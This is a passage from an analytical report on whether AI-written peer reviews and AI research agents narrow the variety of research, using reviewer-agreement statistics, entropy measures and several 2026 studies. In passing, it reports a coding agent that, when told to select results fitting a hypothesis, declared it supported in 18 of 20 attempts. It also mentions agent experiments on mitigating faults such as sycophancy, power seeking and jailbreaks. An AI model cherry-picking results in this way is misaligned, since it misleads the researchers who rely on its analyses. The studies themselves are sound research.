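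The variance within papers fell only slightly, from 2.12 to 1.81. The variance between papers more than doubled, from 0.37 to 0.90, because reviewers mostly raised the scores of papers that the conference accepted. The records don't show whether the higher scores led to the acceptances or followed them.

If reviewers learned something from the authors' replies, more agreement would mean better judgment. To test the alternative, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who learned nothing. They generated first-round scores from their model, then replaced each one with the final score of a real review that had started with the same score and about as far from its co-reviewers' average. The simulated reviewers changed their scores about as often as the real ones, and in the same direction, but their changes depended only on the scores.

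In the simulation for 2025, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26 while selection got worse. Before the changes, 61.3% of the papers selected were truly among the best 32%, and afterwards only 57.7% were. For 2024, the figure dropped from 62.8% to 59.6%. Only about a third of the papers that the changes added to the selection belonged there, compared with half of those they removed. This makes sense because a low score is some evidence that a paper has a problem, and raising it towards the other scores discards part of that evidence.

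The simulation doesn't show that ICLR's real discussions do harm. It reproduces only about three-fifths of the gain in agreement, and the rest may come from reviewers learning about the paper or following one another more closely than they do in the simulation. In a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. Their average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after, so discussion hardly brought the two committees closer. However, some authors put more effort into their replies to one committee, which may have hidden a gain.

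An indicator should use the scores raters recorded before they saw anyone else's. The alignment raters in Baig and colleagues' study revised their scores after talking, and an indicator built on revised scores could rise or fall with how much the raters talked.

Agreement statistics cannot separate sound judgment from a shared mistake, no matter when they are collected. Arbuzov and colleagues define quality as whatever the reviewers of a paper have in common, including any taste they share. If every rater picked up the same mistaken preference from AI-written research, that preference would count as quality, B would grow, and reviewing would appear to have become more reliable.

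### Who sits on the panel

Disagreement can also fall when nobody changes their mind. Suppose two schools differ by 4 points over a paper, one giving it 8 and the other 4, and members of each school agree perfectly. If a share p of the panel belongs to one school, the variance of the scores is

p × (1 − p) × 4²

If two groups of raters score a paper four points apart, the variance of the scores is 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = 4 on an evenly split panel and 0.9 × 0.1 × 16 = 1.44 on a panel split 90 to 10. Disagreement drops by almost two-thirds, although every rater would still give the paper the same score as before.

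The intraclass correlation changes even more. Suppose half the papers report benchmark results and half offer proofs. Raters from the measurement school, who judge progress by tests, give the benchmark papers 8 and the proofs 4, and theory-first raters do the reverse.

| Measurement : theory-first | Variance within papers | Variance between papers | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
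| 70 : 30 | 3.36 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90 : 10 | 1.44 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| 100 : 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 1 |

On the even panel, every paper averages 6, so the scores can't distinguish between papers. On the 90 to 10 panel, benchmark papers average 7.6 and proofs 4.4, and a reward model trained on these scores would learn to score proofs low. The disagreement between schools now looks like a reliable difference in quality. The numbers are invented, and real scores are much noisier, but the arithmetic applies to any panel whose minority is shrinking.

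A better quantity to track is the interaction between school and item, which measures how much the schools differ about which papers are good. For a given school and paper it is

interaction = (the school's average for the paper) − (the school's average for all papers) − (the paper's average) + (the overall average)

where the paper's average and the overall average give each school the same weight, however many raters it has. In the example, the theory-first school gives proofs 8, and the three averages are all 6, so its interaction for a proof is 8 − 6 − 6 + 6 = 2. For a benchmark paper it is −2. The variance of the interaction is 4 on every panel in the table except the last, because the number of raters from each school no longer enters the calculation. Epidemiologists do something similar when they compare death rates in two countries as if both had the same mix of ages.

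The interaction also excludes differences in overall strictness. If theory-first raters scored every paper two points lower than everyone else, raw disagreement would be considerable, but the schools would still rank the papers identically and the interaction would be zero.

The interaction would shrink if the schools really did converge. If theory-first raters came to think better of benchmark papers and gave them 6 instead of 4, and nothing else changed, the interaction would fall from 2 points to 1.5, and its variance from 4 to 2.25.

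This measure is noisy for a small school, because the school's average depends on very few people. If individual scores have a variance of 2 around their school's view, the average of two raters will typically differ from that view by about a point, so the raters would have to score dozens of the same papers before the estimate became useful. When the school has no raters left, as in the last row of the table, the interaction can't be calculated. An analyst should then report it as missing, because readers could take a zero to mean that the schools had come to agree.

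Grouping raters by their current school can hide convergence. Suppose half of the theory-first raters come to favor benchmarks and start calling themselves measurement researchers. The other half are as hostile to benchmarks as before, so an analyst who uses the current labels will find the interaction unchanged and miss the conversion. It is safer to record each rater's school at the start and follow the same people, replacing those who leave with others from the same school where possible.

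ICLR's public scores can't supply this measure because the records that Arbuzov and colleagues used don't identify the reviewers. Baig and colleagues' ratings can't either, since all ten of their raters did empirical work. Calculating it would require recruiting a panel from several schools of thought and keeping it together for years. Even then, the interaction might shrink because the raters have good reason to agree. A reference panel kept away from AI-produced research could help to distinguish justified agreement from homogenization.

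### When reasons converge and scores don't

Two reviewers can both give a paper a 5 for unrelated reasons, or give it a 3 and a 6 after noticing the same flaw. A second reviewer is useful mostly for noticing what the first one missed, which scores hardly show.

In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) directly measured the overlap in reviewers' reasons. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed every criticism in each review and then grouped those that described the same problem in the same part of the paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises eight problems, the other raises five, and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

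At ICLR the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviews contained about as many criticisms in both years, 7.2 on average in 2026 and 7.3 in 2027, but three reviews together covered fewer distinct problems, 19.0 instead of 19.9. A third reviewer added 5.46 problems that the other two had not raised, down from 6.12. Overlap also rose in the latest cycles at NeurIPS and at ICML, another large machine learning conference. Among the journals, it rose most at F1000 and PLOS.

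Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that agreement in first-round scores fell from 0.20 to 0.19 between the same two ICLR conferences. The measured overlap in reasons nearly doubled over that year, but someone who had only the scores would have found no convergence.

Language models may be making reviews more alike. Gusev ran all the reviews through a detector of AI-written text and compared pairs of reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, two flagged reviews overlapped by 3.0 points more than two unflagged ones in 2024 and 2025, and by 4.5 points more in 2026 and 2027. In a combined analysis of five journal sources, the gap was 5.4 points.

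This gap might have been an artifact of style, since a language model could find it easier to match two reviews written in the same polished prose. Gusev therefore had GPT-6 Luna rewrite pairs of human reviews from before 2023 while keeping their content. Polishing the language raised the overlap by only 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9. The detector might also have been picking out people who have always made commonplace criticisms. To check, Gusev took ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023, when few or no reviewers could have used ChatGPT, and flagged the 45% with the highest detector scores. Pairs of flagged reviews did not overlap meaningfully more than the rest, with gaps of −3.3 points in 2020, −1.2 in 2021 and 2022, and 0.2 in 2023.

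Flagged reviews do not account for the whole rise. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If overlap had risen by that much for every pair, the total rise would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, though Gusev calls this split an accounting and not an estimate of what language models caused. Some reviewers whose reviews were not flagged may have taken their points from a model and written them up themselves.

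The figures have other weaknesses. Language models did all of the extracting and grouping. Three other models also found a rise between 2026 and 2027, of 7.9 to 9.6 points on a smaller sample, but they could be making the same mistakes. The detector flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. People who use AI may also differ from people who don't in ways that affect what they criticize. The 2027 reviews date from eight days after publication, so later changes might alter the result, and two conferences are too few to establish a trend.

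Overlap can also increase for a good reason. If a paper has a serious flaw, every careful reader should find it, and a tool could help them all do so. The drop in distinct problems from 19.9 to 19.0 suggests that this doesn't fully explain the increase, because the total would have grown if reviewers had kept their own observations and added a shared one. Gusev did not examine whether the shared criticisms are correct, which matters most.

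### How alike are AI reviewers?

Several studies have asked whether AI reviewers resemble each other more than human reviewers do. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI agents review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and compared these lists on a scale where 1 means identical. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81 when written by humans and 0.88 when written by the agents. The agents also repeated phrases across papers. One model used "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in under 1%.

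In the reviews ICLR actually received, the difference was much smaller. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if a detector classed them as fully AI-generated, and 0.467 otherwise. This measure mixes wording with content, so Gusev counted separate criticisms. Gusev also cites *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* by Hou and colleagues (2026), which likewise found that AI-generated reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do.

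*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared individual criticisms of papers in other sciences. Forty-five scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Different AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of cases, and different human reviewers in 3%. However, a single AI reviewer made about as many of a human's criticisms as another human did (27% against 26%), and about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human had raised. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel may therefore widen the range of criticism, but using several risks making it more uniform.

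AI raters can also distort agreement statistics, so an indicator of human convergence should exclude them. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. A panel of one human and three AI reviewers has three AI–human pairs and three AI–AI pairs. If those correlations held, their average would be (3 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.49) / 6 = 0.32, compared with about 0.2 among human reviewers at ICLR. Agreement would appear to have risen by more than half even if no human had changed how they rate. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that three recent models use a narrower part of the rating scale than humans do, which could also lower raw disagreement.

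Some researchers welcome this consistency. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models can reduce the randomness of peer review. That would help authors whose papers were unlucky with their reviewers. But consistent scores are useful only if they measure something that matters. Baumann and colleagues compared pairs of ICLR papers, one accepted and one rejected. The average human score ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so 71% of the time. The test somewhat favors humans because ICLR bases its decisions partly on the human scores.

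The best evidence on cause and effect comes from a randomized trial at ICML 2026, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Among papers whose authors permitted AI assistance, the organizers sent a random tenth (1,686 papers) only to reviewers who were forbidden to use language models. For the other 15,191, reviewers could be allowed to use a model to understand the paper and polish the review, but not to judge the paper. Average scores were almost identical, at 3.31 with the ban and 3.32 without it, as were acceptance rates, at 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews were about 7% longer where the organizers allowed assistance.

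The trial compared two policies rather than reviewers who used models with reviewers who didn't, and many reviewers broke the rules. In a later survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those with limited permission admitted to a forbidden use. A detector classed 52% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban and 37% for papers under limited permission, so the policies changed behavior, but less than the organizers intended.

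Average scores are also a poor measure of convergence, since raters can move closer together without changing their average. The published results don't include agreement between reviewers, but they give the standard deviation of the papers' average scores, which was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 without it. A large change in agreement would probably have changed that figure, but a rise in B could have hidden a fall in W. The trial also didn't compare the reviewers' reasons, which is where Gusev found the change.

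### Training reviewers on AI-written reviews

None of these studies includes the full feedback loop, in which AI output shapes the judgments that train the next AI. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, which uses models in place of the human raters. They trained a small language model on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review the 2024 papers. They then trained successors on sets of 2024 reviews, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% were written by the model, and tested them all on 2,000 other papers.

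The successors became more uniform as the share of AI-written reviews grew. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, reviews that the same model wrote independently about one paper became about 11% more similar. The scores also bunched together. Their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread over the scale, fell from 2.31 to 2.18 bits. The share of 3s dropped from 20.1% to 11.2%, while the share of 6s rose from 33.4% to 40.0%. This bunching appeared even when only a third of the reviews were AI-written. The successors also became slightly less accurate, matching the official recommendations 72.5% of the time instead of 74.6%.

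Reviews from models trained to write them may vary little even before such a loop begins. *ScholarPeer* (2026) measures how varied reviews are and reports scores of 0.43 for human committees but only 0.01 to 0.02 for fine-tuned models. A system of cooperating agents scored 0.31, so the lack of variety depends partly on design.

Ho and colleagues tried to repair the most affected model by using a limited set of official reviews to adjust its internal activity. Its ratings spread out slightly and its recommendations matched the official ones more often, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone tracking only scores and accuracy. But its separate reviews of the same paper became even more alike.

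More training on official reviews worked better. Ho and colleagues took one successor trained on one-third AI-written reviews and another trained on none, then trained both further on official reviews alone. Afterwards, the two wrote about equally varied reviews. When the further training included AI-written reviews, the model with earlier exposure to them narrowed more than the other. The narrowing was therefore largely reversible for this small model, but reversing it required reviews that the model had not written.

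## Are AI-produced studies covering fewer topics and methods?

Raters' scores are only an indirect measure of homogenization, because they depend on the people judging the research. It can be measured more directly by checking whether AI agents keep choosing the same problems and methods. Two Anthropic experiments did this in alignment research, and larger studies have compared AI-written ideas, proposals and analyses with human ones in other fields. Most of them find that AI output is narrower, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on how it is measured.

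### Four ways to measure variety

Suppose nine agents work on one problem. Seven use self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, one filters the training data, and one combines several models. To put a number on this, an analyst sorts the work into categories and calculates the entropy,

H = −(p₁·log₂ p₁ + p₂·log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of the work in one category. The shares here are 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9, which contribute 0.28, 0.35 and 0.35, so the entropy is about 0.99 bits. It would be zero if all nine agents used self-training, and 1.58 if three agents used each method.

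Entropy in bits is hard to picture, so analysts often convert it into an effective number of categories, 2 to the power H. This is the number of equally popular categories that would have the same entropy. For the seven-one-one split it is almost exactly 2, so the team's three methods give it only about as much variety as an even split between two.

Evenness is the entropy divided by its highest possible value. With three methods on the analyst's list, evenness is 0.99/1.58 = 0.62. If the list has eleven methods, the highest possible value is log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits, and evenness drops to 0.29, even though the agents' choices haven't changed. Nine agents also can't fill eleven categories, so the entropy could only reach log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, if every agent picked a different method. If they picked at random, it would average about 2.5 bits.

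The fourth measure, mean pairwise distance, is the average distance between all pairs of texts, and it doesn't need categories. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. If the distance were 0 between agents using the same method and 1 between all others, the nine agents would score 0.42, because 15 of their 36 pairs use different methods.

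This average can rise even when a field narrows to fewer approaches. In a large field with ten equally popular approaches, each at a distance of 0.5 from the others, the mean is 0.45. If the field shrinks to two equally popular approaches at a distance of 1, the mean rises to 0.5. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, reports a milder version of this. Pushing a model towards eccentric ideas spread the ideas further apart, but they still fell into clusters.

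### Nine agents with and without assigned directions

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment on how to get the best performance from a strong model with only a weaker one to teach it. The experiment compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction to start from. In the other, the agents chose their own directions.

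Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, distillation, data filtering and "other". At each step, the researchers calculated the entropy of these families across the agents that were still working. Agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training. Those with assigned directions stayed spread out, made faster progress and finished with a higher score. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had closed 23% of the gap after spending seven days tuning four published methods.

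The vagueness of the directions mattered. During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with these. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate reduced this skew but didn't remove it. Many of the ideas also sounded sensible but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted time.

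The comparison's main weakness is that it included only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck. The researchers estimated their uncertainty by resampling agents within a team, which works best when the agents are independent. But these agents could read one another's findings and copy one another's code. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that proposals from collaborating agents come out of their shared history and are not independent samples. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the published bands suggest.

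Entropy can also fall as agents finish their work. The researchers dropped points with fewer than five agents, but the highest possible entropy is still only 2.32 bits with five agents, compared with 3.17 with nine. That might explain some narrowing late in a run, but it doesn't explain a collapse near the start or a difference between the teams when both had all their agents.

### A favorite method for every fault

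In the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, teams of five agents produced 1,601 methods while trying to mitigate ten different faults. For each fault, the agents strongly favored one kind of training. Of the sycophancy methods, 98% were based on the published technique of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers attribute this concentration to the dominant literature, and the agents working on each fault did share a survey of earlier work.

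Pooling the faults makes the agents' methods look much more varied. Of all 1,601 methods, 56% mainly used supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), 28% preference optimization and 14% self-distillation, in which a model learns from a modified version of itself. If the remaining 2% count as one category, the entropy is about 1.5 bits, or 2.8 effective methods. Most of that variety exists because the agents favored different methods for different faults. Someone who tracked only the pooled figure could miss an almost complete collapse in variety within each topic.

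To track variety over time, Chen and colleagues sorted each fault's methods into seven to ten families taken from the literature on that fault, then calculated entropy in a moving window of 41 methods. Averaged over the ten faults, evenness stayed near 0.5 and declined slightly. For a fault with eight families, that is 1.5 bits, or just under three effective methods. On most faults the agents settled on a single mechanism partway through the run, but on privacy violations, hallucination and reward hacking they explored until the end.

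Chen and colleagues conclude that how broadly agents explore does not correlate with performance, because scores kept rising while variety stayed roughly flat. This is weak evidence that breadth is useless, since they plotted the best score so far, which can only go up, and evenness barely moved. The two curves would have looked unrelated whether or not breadth helped. Agents reached about 80% of their final score by the end of the first quarter of a run, which could be because they explored more at the start or because early improvements are easier to find.

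A separate experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) was a better test. Chen and colleagues ran three types of team, seven times each. The first type received no human idea, the second received one idea from an experienced researcher that all five agents shared, and the third received a different idea for each agent. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams sharing an idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three types were near 0.4 bits, roughly the value when ten of every eleven methods belong to one family. Their scores were also similar throughout, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

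The agents could still change methods, however. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimization around the midpoint, once it performed better. Entropy is a poor guide to such a switch. If 90% of methods are of type A and 10% are of type B, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and it is the same if the shares are later reversed. It rises only during the changeover, reaching 1 bit when the shares are equal. To see whether a field can still change methods, an analyst has to record which method is most common as well as how dominant it is.

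The agents could switch methods because a benchmark showed which one was better. A team that had narrowed this much in fuzzy work would have no such signal.

### Why both experiments can be right

Assigned directions seem to have helped in the first experiment and not in the second, but the two experiments tested different things. In the first, the assignments kept the agents working in different directions. In the second, the agents soon abandoned their different starting points, so the supposedly diverse teams were as narrow as the others most of the time. The second experiment therefore shows that varied starting points don't guarantee lasting variety, but it provides little evidence about what lasting variety would have achieved.

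The instructions probably contributed. Chen and colleagues told each agent to implement the human idea it was given faithfully, then improve it, and to drop it if another mechanism clearly worked better. A shared leaderboard let the agents quickly see what was scoring best. Wen and colleagues gave their agents broad directions, which may leave more to explore than one specific idea does.

The problems also differed. The literature already contained techniques that worked fairly well for the ten faults, whereas published methods for weak-to-strong training closed only about a fifth of the gap. Variety helps more when the obvious method is likely to be wrong. Suppose exactly one of eleven methods works, and the ten besides the favorite are equally likely to be the one. Nine agents can all try the favorite, or they can try nine different methods, including the favorite. If the favorite has a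 90% chance of working, spreading out raises the chance of success from 90% to 98%, but the agents can no longer refine one good method together. If the favorite has a 20% chance, spreading out raises the chance of success from 20% to 84%.

Sharing results can make agents more alike and still be useful. In a single-run comparison on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues found that agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. The researchers also tried forcing agents to be different by accepting only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, and this had mixed effects too.

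*FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for machine learning agents, offers some outside support for the first result. When different agents ran on the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. When the same agent ran on different models, diversity alone did not determine which did better, because the models also differed in reasoning and coding ability. These are correlations, and the agents that explored more widely also differed from the others in other ways.

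The entropy figures from the two Anthropic experiments aren't directly comparable either. Wen and colleagues measured how much the agents differed from one another at a given moment, while Chen and colleagues pooled a team's proposals over time. If nine agents changed method together every few hours, Wen's measure would stay at zero and Chen's could be high. If each agent kept to its own method, both would be high.

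### How AI-written ideas compare with human papers

Neither experiment shows whether human researchers would have been more varied, and the best evidence on that question comes from other fields. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas with five agent designs and five language models. The ideas covered 155 research areas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. Each run started from five related papers, and most of the agents could search for more. All the agents had instructions to propose something novel.

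Within a research area, the mean pairwise distance was 7.5% lower for AI ideas (0.554) than for human papers (0.599). The gap appeared with every agent design and every model, and in every field except mathematics. GPT-5.4, the most capable model, had one of the lowest figures, at 0.518. Ideas from different agent designs were 0.572 apart on average, and ideas from different models 0.570, so combining several designs or models would have increased variety only slightly and not to the human level.

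It is hard to say how much a gap of 0.045 matters, because cosine distance has no natural unit. A second finding is easier to interpret, which is that AI ideas stayed much closer to the five papers they started from (a distance of 0.322) than later human papers citing those papers did (0.410). The agents produced many variations on what they had read.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared ideas by category instead of by distance in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science, identified four to eight earlier works behind each one, and asked nine language models to propose a new idea from the same works. Another model then assigned every idea one of seven reasons for doing the research and one of seven ways of doing it.

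| | Evenness of reasons | Effective number | Evenness of approaches | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.926 | 6.1 | 0.920 | 6.0 |
| Most varied model | 0.758 | 4.4 | 0.879 | 5.5 |
| Least varied model | 0.550 | 2.9 | 0.723 | 4.1 |

Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas rested on the claim that two literatures, methods or kinds of evidence were disconnected and should be joined, compared with 12% of human papers. Human researchers more often replaced a faulty component or separated two things that others had confused.

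The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told the models to look for gaps across the papers, but Chen, Zhao and Cohan tried other wordings and found the same preference. Giving two of the models fuller summaries of the earlier papers didn't weaken it, and letting them reason at length strengthened it. One small model's share of connecting ideas rose from 50% to 71%, and its evenness fell from 0.66 to 0.48. Two different models given the same papers also produced ideas more like each other's than like the human idea.

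Both studies compare models' ideas with published papers, but only the papers have made it through months of experiments, discussion and review. Human researchers may also start with many ideas about connecting things and drop the ones that turn out badly. Comparing AI ideas with the ideas people have before they do the work would settle the question.

### Topics can narrow while methods don't

One study covers research on automated research itself. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with papers people published in 2026. For automated research, agents running on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote as many proposals as there were human papers. The researchers counted the different tasks and methods in each collection.

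| | Tasks | Methods | Task–method pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents choosing freely | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Agents shown which directions were crowded | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Agents with assigned topics | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Agents with assigned topics who could see earlier proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

Without guidance, the agents covered 18% as many tasks and 38% as many methods as people did. Telling them which directions were crowded made hardly any difference, but assigning topics restored much of the range. In the nine-agent experiment, assigning directions also kept the agents' work from becoming too similar.

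The last group used more combinations of task and method than people did, which made it the most varied group by that count, but it was less varied than human papers on a stricter measure. Zhong and colleagues broke each idea into parts, such as its problem, motivation and proposed approach, and calculated how much of it no similar proposal shared, giving more weight to rarer kinds of match. In automated research, free-choosing agents on the same model scored 23%, the last group 74% and human papers 88%. No group of agents reached the human level with any of the six models or in any of the four research areas. A collection of proposals can therefore cover nearly the full range of task and method labels even when the ideas themselves overlap.

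Tang and Yang found a similar contrast between questions and methods. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas had a research question that was absent from their five starting papers, but 90.4% introduced a new method. However, a method counts as new if those five papers don't use it, so thousands of ideas could all introduce the same "new" method. Chen, Zhao and Cohan's results don't have this problem and support the same contrast, since models fell further below people in their reasons for doing research than in their approaches.

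The split is more concrete in data analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the task 20 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20 human teams. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per attempt, about three times as many as the human teams, while Codex fitted about as many as the human teams.

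The two agents varied their methods of analysis more than their choice of countries. Claude Code used a wide range of estimation methods and planned some checks that no human team had. But half of its attempts used the same 13 countries as the original paper on the question, compared with a quarter of the human teams. At most a tenth of either agent's attempts included Eastern Europe, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

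Codex produced as many models as the human teams, but its models were more alike. Alizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that Codex matched the humans' methodological diversity is therefore true only of the number of models. The researchers measured the similarity of two models by dividing the number of choices they shared by the number that either one made. The typical figure was 0.70 for two Codex models, and about 0.45 for two human models or two Claude Code models.

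Varied methods didn't guarantee independent conclusions either. When the researchers told the agents to select results that fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 2 of 20. Like the switch in training methods, this reversal leaves the entropy of the conclusions at 0.47 bits.

Alignment research could narrow in its topics or its methods. When people choose the problems, as Chen and colleagues did with their ten faults, topics stay varied by design and any narrowing is in the methods used on each one. When agents choose their own problems, topics are likely to narrow first, and the number of methods may stay high for some time. An indicator should therefore report topic entropy separately from the average entropy of methods within a topic. The two add up to the entropy of all topic–method pairs, so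 no variation is missed or counted twice.

### Real grant proposals

These results all come from experiments. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied researchers' ordinary use of AI by examining about 5,700 confidential grant proposals from two American universities and 131,000 public awards. The grants came from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The team estimated from word frequencies how much of each abstract a language model had written or revised, and measured each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before.

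Proposals with more AI involvement tended to be less distinctive. Among awards, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement corresponded to a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH. The analysis compared proposals by the same researcher, so the pattern isn't simply due to conventional researchers using more AI. But a researcher might use AI more for routine proposals than for unusual ones, so Qian and colleagues describe their results as correlations rather than effects of AI.

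The researchers did rule out one simple explanation, that AI makes abstracts sound alike without changing the ideas. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, and the rewritten versions were, on average, almost exactly as distinctive as the originals.

At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were also about four percentage points more likely to receive funding, while at NSF there was no clear relationship. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian says that as far as the team knows, both agencies rely on human reviewers. One possible explanation for the NIH result is that reviewers prefer safe projects and AI helps people propose them. If so, NIH reviewers are already rewarding AI-assisted work that resembles what the agency funded before, which is one of the steps needed for a feedback loop that homogenizes research.

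However, this measure of distinctiveness has two drawbacks for tracking a field. It compares proposals with last year's awards rather than with each other, so if every researcher moved to the same new topic, their proposals would all score as distinctive despite being almost identical. The percentiles also compare grants within a single year, so the average stays near the 50th percentile even if the whole field narrows. Qian and colleagues got consistent results from the raw distances, which would be better to follow over time.

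### What else can change the numbers

Both entropy and the effective number of methods depend on how the analyst defines the categories. In the example with nine agents, suppose the analyst splits self-training into three methods, used by three, two and two agents. Entropy rises from 0.99 to 2.20 bits, and the effective number of methods rises from 2.0 to 4.6. Analysts face the same choice with real data. In the main sycophancy run, nearly all methods trained a model on its own answers, but 74% also steered the model's internal activity, so an analyst could count them as one method or as several.

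A list drawn from existing literature also has no category for something new. Five unrelated inventions would all be classified as "other" and look like concentration. A list can also be too narrow to show that whole kinds of research are missing. All of Wen and colleagues' named families are ways to train or combine models and score the result. Nine agents, each working in a different family, would reach the maximum of 3.17 bits even if none of them did theoretical, conceptual or control research. Detecting homogenization between alignment schools would require categories that cover what each school counts as a contribution.

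Language models did most of the sorting in these studies. Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared their model's sorting with sorting by two of the authors and found high agreement, with kappa scores (which correct for agreement by chance) of 0.84 for reasons and 0.81 for approaches. They used the same 150 papers they had used to refine the categories, so agreement might be lower on other material. In a series that runs for years, replacing the sorting model could by itself cause a jump in the results, so a new model should re-sort some of the old papers before anyone compares its results with earlier ones.

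How similar two texts appear depends on the embedding model, and a general one may place two alignment papers close together because both are about language models. Most robustness checks don't address this. Tang and Yang confirmed their result by measuring how far ideas lie from the center of their research area. This adds little if all the embedding vectors have the same length, because the mean pairwise distance in a large collection is then almost exactly 1 − (1 − R)², where R is the average cosine distance from the center. Qian and colleagues replaced cosine distance with straight-line distance, which ranks pairs in the same order when the vectors have equal length. Repeating the analysis with a different embedding model would be a stronger test in both cases.

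Small samples of studies look less varied than large ones. If agents choose at random among eleven methods, the entropy of their choices averages 2.5 bits for nine agents and 3.4 bits for ninety, even though both groups behave the same way. This affects the two windows that Chen and colleagues used to different degrees. If eight method families were equally popular, entropy would average about 2.5 bits in a window of 11 methods and about 2.9 bits in a window of 41.

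A growing field could therefore appear to diversify while its real variety shrinks. The usual remedy is to compare equal-sized samples from each year, as ecologists do when they count species. Mean pairwise distance doesn't have this bias, though it is still noisy with few papers. Neither method works for papers that aren't independent, such as a thousand proposals from one team of agents.

The variety of agents' output depends heavily on how people instruct them. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, giving a model different personas and practical constraints made its product ideas significantly more diverse. Asking for one idea in each of many separate sessions made the ideas much less diverse, probably because the model couldn't see what it had already suggested. When people chose the problem and the AI proposed the solution, the ideas were more varied than with all but one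 of the other strategies, though people working alone produced even more varied ideas.

A fall in diversity might therefore mean only that a large laboratory has changed its standard prompt. The field's output would still be less varied, but this would be easy to reverse without anyone changing their mind about alignment. Recognizing such cases requires knowing which models and instructions produced the work, which published papers rarely state in full. A laboratory could also run a fixed set of prompts on each new model. If variety falls on those prompts too, the cause lies in the model or the software around it.

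## Do citations concentrate before a field narrows?

Researchers usually read a work before they build on it, so reference lists might start to look alike before the studies themselves do. If so, concentrating citations would give an earlier warning than falling diversity of topics and methods. Citations are also easy to count, since databases already collect them. But they concentrate for many ordinary reasons, and the little evidence that they do so before a field narrows comes mostly from outside alignment research.

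### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of citation concentration is the top 1% share, the percentage of all citations that go to the most-cited 1% of works. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, takes every work into account. It is the average difference in citations between two randomly chosen works, divided by twice the average number of citations per work. It is 0 when all works have the same number of citations and close to 1 when one work in a large field has them all.

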